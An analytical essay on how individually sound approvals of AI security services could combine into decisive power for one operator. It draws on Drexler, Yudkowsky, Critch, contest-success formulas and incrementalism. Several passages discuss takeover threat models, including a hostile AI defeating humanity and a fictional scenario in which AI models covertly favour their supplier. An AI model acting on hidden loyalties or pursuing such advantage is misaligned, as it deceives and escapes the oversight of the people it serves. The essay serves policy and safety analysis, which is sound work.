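# How separately approved AI deployments can add up to decisive power

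## Stabilizing the world with many AI services instead of one act

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Much of it is about alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developer intends. But even if one developer is careful, a careless or hostile one may build a dangerous system a year later. Some writers therefore propose that one actor use a powerful AI to stop everyone else's dangerous projects in a single act. Others propose using many limited AI systems to defend software, watch for threats and enforce rules, which would make the world as a whole harder to attack.

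The second approach is gentler in important respects. But a government or agency can judge each new system on its merits and have good reason to approve it. After enough approvals, whoever directs the systems may be able to overrule everyone else, although nobody agreed to give them that power.

An *AI service* is an AI system deployed for a bounded task, as opposed to an agent that pursues open-ended goals. A *security service* is an AI service that detects, blocks or punishes threats. An *operator* is the person, company or state that directs a set of AI services. An *approval step* is one decision, by a body entitled to make it, that lets an operator deploy or extend one service. The *package* is everything the operator has permission to run. *Decisive power* is the ability to prevail against the combined resistance of everyone else. The question is whether a series of individually sound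 approval steps can produce a package that gives its operator decisive power, and whether anyone would notice in time.

### Drexler's services model

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest version of the many-services approach. Drexler wanted to replace the picture that then dominated discussions of AI risk, in which a single machine mind with its own goals improves itself until nobody can stop it. He started from what AI developers actually produce, which is systems that perform tasks for people. His favorite example is translation, a task that ends once the system has put a text into another language. A translation system would do better the more it knew about history, chemistry and human psychology, and it could know more than any person does without forming a plan for the world.

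Developers can build broad services from narrower ones, including services that coordinate the others. They can also automate the development of new services. Drexler expects this process to extend, piece by piece, to practically every task people perform, and he calls the result comprehensive AI services. These services can include agents such as self-driving cars, which plan and act within a limited job.

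If Drexler is right, the danger shifts from the machines to their users. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said he worried less about whether organizations would make aligned AI than about "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals." He deliberately chose a military example as a hard case. A commander asks AI planners for options that trade off the effect on enemy forces against civilian deaths and international opinion, and then picks one. The commander keeps the choice because people at the top don't like to give up power. The operator's intentions therefore matter a great deal in a world of obedient services, and they matter more as the services get better at obeying.

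Drexler's report then applies the model to world security. Suppose that superintelligent agents with no regard for human values will exist sooner or later. He argues that a world which had prepared for them could live alongside them, and he calls this an "AI-stable world". It rests on four measures:

1. **Design contests between attackers and defenders.** Before any real threat appears, AI "red teams" invent attacks and "blue teams" invent defenses, largely in simulation. The simulations favor the attackers in what they can do. The defenders get an overwhelming advantage in the quantity of their resources, so that a successful defense holds with plenty to spare.
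2. **Early deployment of security services.** The winning defenses go into the real world ahead of the threat, with more computing power and equipment than they should need.
3. **Surveillance.** Its job is to gather enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could physically do.
4. **Physical security measures.** These forestall the threats that surveillance finds. Drexler concedes that crude versions might need forceful intervention or tight limits on what people may own, and he expects better designs to get by with milder ones.

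A large part of this approach's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment for a general-purpose agent. But the services must be, in Drexler's words, "impartial" and "genuinely defensive". He has in mind what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. States already protect themselves through police, intelligence and weapons, but most defensive weapons can also be used to attack, so one state's protection frightens its neighbors into arming.

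Much depends on the four measures being impartial. Together, they would give whoever directed them knowledge of the limits of everyone's physical capabilities, the means to act against any threat they found, and a wide margin of strength over every attacker. A single operator in control of all this would hold something very close to decisive power. Drexler distinguishes great capability from a monopoly on it, and uses the distinction to argue that a hostile agent arriving late in a prepared world would have no special advantage. That argument doesn't rule out an advantage for the people who did the preparing. Elsewhere in the report, he allows that fast progress with proprietary tools could concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leading group. His model is also compatible with the opposite arrangement, which he mentions, in which different organizations hold complementary capabilities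 and so depend on one another.

Drexler is firmer in rejecting the familiar alternative, a single AI agent that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He finds it impossible to define those values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust with the job. He also objects on strategic grounds that anyone who tried to seize control, "whether openly or by attempted stealth", would probably set off what he calls preemptive opposition, in which other strong powers see the attempt coming and move to stop it before it succeeds. He offers no cases in support, but the history of territorial seizures can help test whether rivals really do react in time.

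Drexler acknowledges that he leaves two issues open. The first is how powerful and cautious actors might come to see their interests as aligned enough to reach an AI-stable world. The second is the "entrenchment of constitutional orders", meaning that such an effective security system could fix in place whatever political arrangement it protected. Both affect who ends up controlling the package. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay recommending him to other researchers, identifies similar gaps in his later work, including how far economic power will concentrate when only a few companies can afford the largest models, and how a world of the type he describes might go badly wrong.

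Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes part of the path. It treats intelligence as a resource that institutions can organize much as they already organize people. Competing AI systems draft plans, humans choose among the plans, specialized systems carry out bounded pieces, and other systems check the results. The framework also describes a "late pivot" to defense, in which governments keep competing while their analysts quietly prepare an alternative. When a crisis breaks the old consensus, leaders who never commissioned the alternative find it ready, and they deploy defensive systems quickly and at a scale that makes attack pointless. Negotiated transparency lets rivals confirm that the systems are defensive.

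Drexler argues that abundance would give an actor with a lead reason to agree to this. If AI could enlarge the world's resources a thousandfold, holding 90 percent of them instead of 50 would hardly be worth an existential gamble. A footnote specifies that the value of resources grows with their logarithm and that the actor is considering "a single, large move (not a series of small steps)". The second condition matters a lot. On a logarithmic scale, going from a 50 to a 90 percent share is worth ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.6, whatever the size of the total. A thousandfold expansion is worth ln(1000), about 6.9, and no sensible actor would risk that for 0.6. But if the same expansion arrives in steps of 10 percent, each step is worth only ln(1.1), about 0.1. For an actor who looks only one step ahead, the larger share is then worth about six times as much as the growth. The case for restraint therefore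 works when everyone can see the whole transition, but is much weaker when the transition comes in small steps.

### The pivotal act

The rival approach is a *pivotal act*, a single large action by one actor that moves the world off a path to AI catastrophe. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, has a reference page that defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, according to the same page, researchers were using it for good events that "upset the current gameboard". The page compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is helpful but not pivotal.

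The definition is strict because researchers could otherwise justify almost any modest project as "relevant" to saving the world. But a service that patches software or screens DNA orders looks like a small contribution on its own, so anyone using the definition to search for decisive actions would reject every service in a package without considering their combined effect.

The best-known case for a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that many actors will eventually be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Holding back would only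 delay the danger, and building a system that is safe because it is weak wouldn't stop the others from building a strong one. He concludes that somebody has to use a powerful AI to stop the rest while few actors have one.

His standard example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that most AI runs on. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the job takes, not as a proposal.

Yudkowsky says that people have looked for a milder option, a "pivotal weak act," and found none, because none exists. Preventing every other group on Earth from building AGI takes a lot of power, since some of those groups will resist and are about as capable as the group trying to stop them. An AI that can beat them can't be what he calls passively safe, meaning too weak to do serious harm even if its goals are wrong. He also points out that its makers can't practice with a thousand failed attempts at burning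 all the GPUs, because people will notice.

Yudkowsky aims this argument at single acts, but it doesn't depend on the number of steps. If stopping every dangerous project takes great power, then a package of services that does so has great power too, even if it was assembled gradually. Drexler's best reply is that defense can also provide safety. Secure software, for example, protects its users without giving anyone power over potential attackers. The power needed to stabilize the world therefore depends on how much protection such defenses can provide and how much still requires surveillance and force. Drexler's own list includes both defenses of this kind and measures that rely on surveillance or force.

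### Critch's pivotal process, and who would run it

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepted much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis but objected to the plan. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) argued that the harm begins long before anyone acts. If an AI company intends to shut down its competitors by force once it has the means, it must hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world, and those people will have trouble trusting outsiders and eventually one another. Competitors learn of the intention when staff change jobs. They then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race to get those means first.

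Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and no explosives, but that AI companies were the wrong people to plan it. He thought they could instead show neutral and influential outsiders what their systems can do, and let a broader group build the regulation. One commenter answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other, so a project with less of one needs more of the other. The many-services approach fits this description fairly well, since it replaces a technical feat with a long series of permissions.

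Two months later, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) added a constructive proposal, the *pivotal process*, in which many actors each carry out part of the same large change that a pivotal act would bring about. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters stands ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a share, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territories.

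Critch gave two main reasons to prefer the process. It is safer because it can happen piecemeal instead of changing the whole world at once. It is also easier because it doesn't keep raising alarm about people who mean to transform the world on their own, and because no laboratory has to fill its staff with people willing to do that. He admitted that the coordination would be very hard and did not predict success.

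Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters in the finished system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He called the implied operator a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether anyone could be sure that it would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, whereas a proposal with vague details sounds milder.

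Critch and Yudkowsky were partly addressing different questions, since Critch had asked his readers to assume the outcome so that he could compare ways of reaching it, while Yudkowsky was asking about the outcome itself. Still, the objection stands, because dividing up the construction of a system doesn't determine who commands it afterwards. Other commenters under Critch's post pointed out that someone has to decide what counts as a rogue AI, and how to tell one from a criminal hacker, an intelligence agency or a security researcher running a test. Someone also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable when each could destroy equipment, and whether to fire if the emitters belong to the United States and the suspect computer is in China or Russia. A company that designs emitters, or a state that installs them, can finish its own part without making any of these decisions.

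Equipment of this type also does not need many people to operate it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools as emergency responses. He selected them partly because one actor could, in principle, carry them out alone and at short notice.

### What the missing alarm does

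Drexler and Critch both rely on how powerful actors respond to a grab for control. Drexler sees their alarm as a protection, because it would lead them to preemptively oppose an attempt to take over the world, while Critch sees it as a hazard, because frightened competitors race and take risks. Both can be right, since fear of a takeover may deter the attempt but also make everybody more reckless in the meantime.

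A gradual process with little alarm avoids the recklessness. Whether it also gives up the deterrence depends on why nobody is alarmed. There may be nothing to fear, because the services really are defensive and different operators hold them, or each addition may be too small to frighten anyone while the total keeps growing. These two situations can look alike from the outside for a long time. Drexler's claim covers open and stealthy attempts to take control, but a series of public, lawful approvals is neither, because nothing is hidden and nobody announces such an attempt.

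When AI services are introduced gradually, a body that dislikes how the first one turned out can refuse the second. A single overwhelming act offers no such chance, which is a serious reason not to consider gradual change the more dangerous route. The worry is that its safety depends on somebody examining the accumulated power, and the calm that makes this route attractive also removes the usual reason to do so.

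Yudkowsky's more recent position avoids this difficulty. The Decoder, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, quoted him as saying he would call his book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down. MIRI (2026) also reports widespread calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. A treaty needs many actors, as Critch's process does, but they see the entire arrangement before they sign. It is unclear whether states would ever sign one.

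### Five approvals, one operator

Suppose a company with very capable AI offers to run security services for a group of allied countries. Over several years, it applies to five different bodies for approval, and each one grants it.

| Service | Body that approves it | What the body asks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch critical software | Cybersecurity agency | Will hospitals, banks and power grids be harder to hack? |
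| Monitor large computing sites | AI safety regulator | Will we learn of dangerous training runs in time? |
| Screen DNA orders | Health ministry | Will fewer people obtain the makings of a pathogen? |
| Cut off flagged computers | Telecommunications regulator | Can we stop a rogue system before it spreads? |
| Direct defensive drones | Defense ministry | Can we stop an attack that is too fast for human crews? |

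None of the five is far-fetched. ARIA (2025), a British research funding agency, describes the first, hardening critical systems, as part of protecting the public from AI. It cites an American military research program that showed a decade earlier how mathematical proofs can make software meaningfully secure, and suggests AI may make the same process faster and cheaper. Screening orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens is an established idea in biosecurity.

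Suppose also that every service works as the company promised and that each removes a real danger. Nobody lies in an application. Each body has the legal authority to make its decision and is right to approve the service, given the evidence it has.

The case differs from Critch's immune system in that a single operator runs every part, with approval from many bodies, whereas he imagined many actors who each build and run a part. This operator can change the software that a country depends on, see where the large computers are, refuse a laboratory its materials, disconnect a machine and send drones. All five bodies practice *step review*, meaning each judges its own approval step in isolation. Under *series review*, a body would judge the new step together with all the earlier ones. The telecommunications regulator would then have to consider that the company asking to disconnect computers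 already monitors the sites where the largest ones stand and has access to much of the software that runs on the rest. As things stand, the regulator must by statute consider the network, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether one company should hold all five permissions at once.

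## How separate services combine into decisive power

Whether the company in the five-service example could overrule everyone else depends partly on what its services can do together and partly on what others can do. Even a large set of services might give its operator little power over equally strong rivals, but a modest set could be enough if nobody else has anything comparable.

### Power depends on the opposition

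The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance". *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) quotes the rest of the definition, which adds that the source of this probability doesn't matter. Money, legal authority, weapons and access to software all count. Because power is a probability, it can grow in small amounts, and it can grow while the operator does nothing if other people lose their ability to resist.

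In the extreme case, an actor has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources that would allow it "to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this concept. Decisive power is nearly the same as a decisive strategic advantage, and an operator can have it without ever using it.

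Bostrom also wrote about "cognitive superpowers", such as software hacking, strategic planning and economic production. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its abilities in that area "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization", so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler calls abilities that are enormous by present standards "supercapabilities", and he expects superintelligent AI to bring them as a matter of course. But a superpower also requires that others lack the same abilities, and people have some choice about whether that happens. A superhuman hacker, for example, would have no superpower over machines that run provably secure software.

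Nobody can tell from a service's specification alone whether it gives its operator decisive power, because that also depends on what rivals have. A fleet of defensive drones that could defeat any army today would not be decisive if ten states had equally good fleets.

### Why services are worth more together

To enforce a ban on certain training runs, the company needs to be able both to monitor computing sites and to disconnect computers. Monitoring alone would reveal a forbidden run but not stop it, and without monitoring the company wouldn't know which computers to disconnect. If its monitoring finds 90 percent of forbidden runs and it can disconnect 90 percent of those it finds, it can stop 81 percent of all forbidden runs.

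The other permissions complement these two in the economist's sense, meaning that they are worth more together. DNA screening lets the company withhold materials from a laboratory that could work offline, and the drones protect the company's own sites if somebody retaliates. But a second service that monitors the same sites would add little, so the number of permissions is a poor guide to the power they give.

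Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, reached a similar conclusion about a hostile AI. Where attack is easier than defense, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough to defeat humanity. But the AI would also need production and logistics, because without them it couldn't survive the collapse of the civilization that ran its power plants. Sotala added that an attacker has less reason to hold back when it can choose its targets precisely and spare the resources it depends on. Monitoring and disconnection together let an operator do both.

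Research on teams of AI agents has also found complementarity, but in the teams' capabilities rather than their power over anyone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes the trends, and a coordinating agent assembles the report, which none of them could have produced alone. They argue that general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of narrower systems like this. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models workers who each have a single skill and shows that a well-matched team can outperform any of its members.

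Such gains aren't automatic. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews evidence that groups of language-model agents do well as integrated units with shared objectives and less well as loose collections. According to *Organizing Intelligence*, OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems still struggle to get them to coordinate productively, because the agents readily settle into working independently during training. Five services approved by five different bodies could therefore remain separate tools for a long time.

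The change can also come quickly once somebody connects them. Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork to develop gradually or suddenly, the latter for instance when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that an operator could cross the threshold just by improving how agents communicate and route work. No individual agent would change, so testing them separately wouldn't detect the crossing. For the company, the equivalent would be a data link that sends every alert from the monitoring service straight to the service that disconnects computers.

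### The chance of prevailing

Economists have a standard formula for contests of strength, which they owe to Gordon Tullock. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied it to conflicts ranging from wars to lawsuits. If two sides commit resources C₁ and C₂, the ratio of their chances of winning is (C₁/C₂)^m. Let r be the operator's strength divided by the strength of all its opponents together, and let p be the operator's chance of prevailing. The odds p/(1 − p) then equal r^m, which gives:

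p = r^m / (1 + r^m)

The number m measures how strongly an advantage decides the outcome. A side that is twice as strong as its opponent wins two times out of three if m is 1, and four times out of five if m is 2. As m grows, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%. Hirshleifer concluded in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) that rivals with no authority above them can remain in balance only if m is low enough. The formula is a reasonable default because theorists can derive it in four quite different ways, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found in a survey of such functions.

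Suppose an operator starts half as strong as everyone else combined, so r is 0.5, and let m be 2. Each of 20 approval steps then raises r by 10 percent.

| Steps completed | Relative strength r | Chance of prevailing | Added by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20% | |
| 1 | 0.55 | 23% | 3.2 points |
| 8 | 1.07 | 53% | 4.8 points |
| 14 | 1.90 | 78% | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 3.36 | 92% | 1.5 points |

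Over twenty steps, the operator's chance of prevailing rises from 20 percent to about 92 percent, though no single step adds as much as 5 percentage points. Each step multiplies the operator's odds by 1.21 (1.1²), so together they raise the odds from 1:4 to about 11:1. The eighth step adds the most to the chance of prevailing because the two sides are then almost evenly matched.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has measured r or m for any real operator. The result is sensitive to m. With m at 1, the same 20 steps take the operator from 33 to 77 percent. With m at 4, they take it from 6 to 99 percent, and the largest single step adds 9.5 percentage points. Real steps would also be uneven, because services complement each other. If the company already monitors computing sites, permission to disconnect computers might raise r by far more than 10 percent. If the permissions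 had come in the opposite order, the monitoring service would have produced the large increase.

The path above also assumes that the opponents' strength stays constant. If it also grows by 10 percent at every step, r never changes and the operator's chance remains 20 percent. If it grows by 5 percent, the operator's chance reaches about 62 percent. So the growth of a package matters only to the extent that it exceeds the growth of everyone else's strength. Some services add to that strength. Better software security, for instance, makes the operator's potential opponents harder to attack.

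Opponents may also respond to the operator's growth. In Papazyan's model of several groups accumulating power over time, close rivals push each other to keep up, which he calls the Red Queen effect. A group that has fallen far behind gains less from each further effort and tends to give up, which economists call the discouragement effect. On the 20-step path, opponents have the most reason to respond around steps seven and eight. If the operator is well past that point before they react, they have less and less reason to try.

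Even equal growth may favor the stronger side. Hirshleifer objected that under Tullock's formula a side that commits nothing loses everything, whereas a country that surrenders usually keeps something. He proposed a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of the ratio, and thought it suited conflicts in which the weaker side has refuges and information is poor. Suppose that strengths of 60 and 40 give the stronger side a 69 percent chance of winning under both formulas. If both sides then double their strength, that chance stays at 69 percent under Tullock's formula but rises to about 84 percent under Hirshleifer's. If Hirshleifer's formula is closer to the truth, a slightly stronger operator could become dominant without growing faster than its rivals.

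### When many hands become one

Suppose that after the twentieth step, five independent operators hold equal shares of the package instead of one operator holding all of it, and that each would help the rest of the world resist a takeover by any of the others. Each operator is then about 0.18 times as strong as everyone else combined, and with m at 2 its chance of prevailing is about 3 percent. If operators join forces, their chance rises to about 17 percent for two, 43 percent for three, 72 percent for four and 92 percent for all five, even though the services are the same.

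Tullock's original formula for many contestants is less reassuring. It gives each operator about 14 percent because it treats the opponents as fighting separately instead of pooling their strength. Both calculations leave out complementarity between services. Complementarity makes dividing the services safer still, because an operator that can only monitor people cannot coerce them.

Giving permissions to different operators doesn't guarantee separate control, because the operators may all depend on one supplier. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Supplying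 these products doesn't put the companies in command of the services that run on them. A chipmaker can refuse future orders but can't direct a drone that uses its chips. A cloud provider can go further and switch a service off, and the company that supplies the AI model may be able to influence every decision the service makes.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, illustrates this last possibility with a fictional company, Apex AI. In the scenario, the US government puts AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisors. All the council's AI systems run on Apex's architecture and favor the company in ways that less advanced models can't detect. Over several years, Apex and its merger partner come to control the council's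 decisions, although the members still vote. The scenario shows how a supplier could gain control without holding most of the votes, though it isn't evidence that this will happen.

Shared updates have a similar effect. Patches help keep outsiders out, but whoever writes the next patch still has a way in. The service strengthens the public's ability to resist the operator only if customers can inspect and refuse an update, or get it from someone else. The same concern applies to services built on one base model. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that AI agents can be copies of a single model, because this reduces conflicting aims within a group. But if five operators use copies of that model, a hidden flaw or loyalty in it would affect all five.

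Sharing data can combine two services even when their operators remain separate. If the operator that monitors computing sites must send its findings to the operator that disconnects computers, the second operator has both the information and the control it needs to coerce others.

Finally, all the services may come under a single command through a merger, an emergency law or force. Stead and Hobbs distinguish AI leads that develop gradually or rapidly from those that arise instantly, when someone hacks the systems, gives them particular loyalties or seizes control of them. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could refuse an order or mount a coup. Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI systems would remove this dependence. A commander who takes over five services run mostly by people still has to persuade many of those people to cooperate,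 but might not have to persuade anyone if AI runs the services.

Drexler answers part of this. He expects that developers will be able to build many different AI systems at any given level of ability and have them compete with and check one another, which makes collusion between the systems easier to prevent. The five bodies could insist that the company's services use different models from different suppliers, but they would probably pay more and the services would work together less smoothly. Dividing a package among operators may not last on its own. In Papazyan's model, an equal distribution of power becomes unstable once there are enough competitors and nothing checks them, and a few end up with most of the power.

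### Advantage without a sudden jump

Many discussions of decisive advantage have assumed a *hard takeoff*, in which one AI quickly becomes vastly superhuman. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a *soft takeoff*, which would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, could also lead to a decisive advantage. He thought a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough to defeat everyone else during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

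Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared two research projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time remains three seconds. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars, much as published research helps every project, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly. Keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would therefore be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years in the 20th century.

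He still partly accepted the conclusion. He thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that small organizations often take control of large ones, so a company that could capture the US government through lobbying and activism wouldn't need to defeat it in a war. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a company could pull so far ahead but agreed that a major power might.

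Forethought argues that a country could gain decisive power over others through economic growth, without attacking them. Once AI can do most work, a country can turn its output into more AI workers, which produce more output. If this makes growth speed up, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40. When the larger one reaches 150, the smaller has reached only 67, and when the larger reaches 420, the smaller is at 93. The larger economy's share of the total has then risen from 60 percent to 82 percent, although both follow the same equation throughout.

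An obvious objection is that if the other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest would together form the larger economy. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought thinks one could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. No country can make everything it needs, so a leader that cut off trade would lose output, but it might accept a temporary loss or separate its economy gradually. Members of a winning bloc might also prefer that nobody start, because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc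 together, and that a single country has a government to prevent such a split.

Forethought takes another objection more seriously: technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, and competing companies in the leading country will want to sell to them. The leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying will decline once AI systems do the research, because no humans will know the important secrets.

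The spread of technology is less of an obstacle for an operator whose strength comes from permissions. Rivals can copy a monitoring program, but they would still need the legal right to install it in every large data center and the authority to disconnect what it finds. They would get these rights only if a government decided to grant them.

Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. If it then acquired physical capital worth $1 trillion and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought thinks capital probably wouldn't double that quickly just after AGI arrives, and expects governments to have strong reasons to intervene.

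Nuclear weapons make any contest with a major power much riskier. In a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez, two guests argue that AI might improve a country's ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, but that near certainty of success would remain extremely hard to reach because nobody can test a first strike against the actual target. Even a strike that was 95 percent effective would be an enormous gamble. The contest formula gives the chance of winning but not how much an actor would lose by failing. An actor that would lose ten times as much from failure as it would gain from success needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, so the operator at the end of the 20 steps could just about justify the attempt. If it would lose a hundred times as much, it would need a 99 percent chance. This kind of deterrence works against an operator that has to attack, but it is much less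 clear what it could do about one that never needs to, such as Forethought's growing country or a company that only uses the permissions it has.

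## Why reviewing each step can miss the total

An operator that gains power through permissions can't gain much if the bodies that grant them refuse. Most of these bodies review each step separately, a method supported by a respectable theory.

### The case for small steps

The political economist Charles Lindblom set out this theory in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He argued that officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, watch what happens and choose again. Textbooks of the time taught them to settle their goals first, then work out every consequence of every option, and only then choose, which Lindblom thought nobody could do for a serious problem. According to *Incrementalism and Implementation*, a set of Harding University lecture notes, taking small steps lets officials learn from past steps what similar ones will probably do, use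 each new step to test the predictions behind the last, and avoid big jumps that could become lasting mistakes.

*Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) applied the argument to the American federal budget. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and the records of committee hearings added many thousands more. Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could understand all this well enough to weigh every item against every other. He also warned that asking people to try might make their decisions worse.

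Lindblom admitted that officials who look at one small change will overlook important effects, but he argued that somebody else will notice them. He imagined a president whose advisers plan a large highway program for defense, traffic and economic development. They ignore the owners of toll roads, who speak up when the plan reaches Congress. They also ignore the churches, whose clergy see years later that too many people go driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back, perhaps without ever connecting the problem to the highways. Together, these decisions might take everything into account even though no single one did.

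This works only if the churches can still respond once they notice. Ten years of empty pews would hurt them but leave them able to respond. If people instead overlook the loss of their own ability to resist an operator, they may discover it when they can no longer reverse it. *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of the theory after fifty years, finds that Lindblom's view of human limits has held up well, but that later research on path dependence challenges his assumption that officials can undo their small steps. Lindblom himself came to think that business elites dominated the process and discouraged ordinary citizens from thinking clearly about it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every interest has an effective watchdog.

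Lindblom's description of Congress also shows a version of this problem. Subcommittees examined segments of the budget largely in isolation, and Congress passed a series of spending bills without ever enacting the budget as a whole, so it often ran a deficit that nobody had chosen. A country could acquire a dominant security operator in much the same way, and this would be harder to notice. Congress generally knows when it has run a deficit because the Treasury can publish the number, but nobody publishes an operator's chance of prevailing over everyone else.

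### The lost railway

The economist Alfred Kahn was interested in people who, unlike Lindblom's officials, make policy without knowing it. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that in the 1950s the railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little to keep the service running and ended it in May 1959, which dismayed many of the people who had been driving.

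Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay of that name. He wrote that a hundred consumers can each make a small choice, and the market can respond with a large change that the same people might have rejected if they had voted on it. The travelers chose between the train and the car one trip at a time, assuming that the train would be there next time, while the railway had to make one long-term choice about whether to run trains at all.

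This can happen without anyone making a mistake, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10,000 residents would each pay $50 to keep the trains for another year, and that every trip by car instead of rail raises the chance of closure by one in 100,000. Driving saves a resident $2, and the added risk of closure costs her only a twentieth of a cent, so she drives. But that added risk costs all the residents together $5. After 100,000 such trips, the residents have saved $200,000 and lost a service worth $500,000 to them.

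It is uncertain whether Ithaca was really like this. Kahn proposed asking residents how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges came to more than people spent on fares, the market had failed to that extent. He reported asking only himself. The same pattern occurs outside railways. The ecologist William Odum pointed out in 1982 that almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts had disappeared between 1950 and 1970. People had converted it in hundreds of small tracts, and nobody had ever asked the public about the overall loss, though voters might well have chosen to keep the marshes.

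A traveler who takes the car isn't deciding anything about the railway, and has no reason to add up the effects of many such choices. A telecommunications regulator does decide whether a company may disconnect computers, and can add up the effects of separate approvals.

### What careful review would catch

Consider again the operator whose chance of prevailing, under the contest formula, rises from 20 to 92 percent over 20 approval steps. Let p₀ be its chance at the start and pₖ its chance after k steps. If a body measures each step against everything already granted, then step k adds pₖ − pₖ₋₁, and the additions sum to:

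(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p₂₀ − p₁₉) = p₂₀ − p₀

All the middle terms cancel, so the 20 additions sum to 72 points. That is the entire increase, so every part of the added risk was present in one of the steps.

The same cancellation applies to benefits. Suppose a body approves a step only if its benefits outweigh the expected harm from the added risk, counting everyone affected and measuring both against the existing package. Each step then improves on the one before, so the finished package must be better than no package. There might still be a better package that the body never considered.

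This is a strong defense of step-by-step decisions. It means that small steps are dangerous only if something goes wrong with the measuring, the adding up or the incentives.

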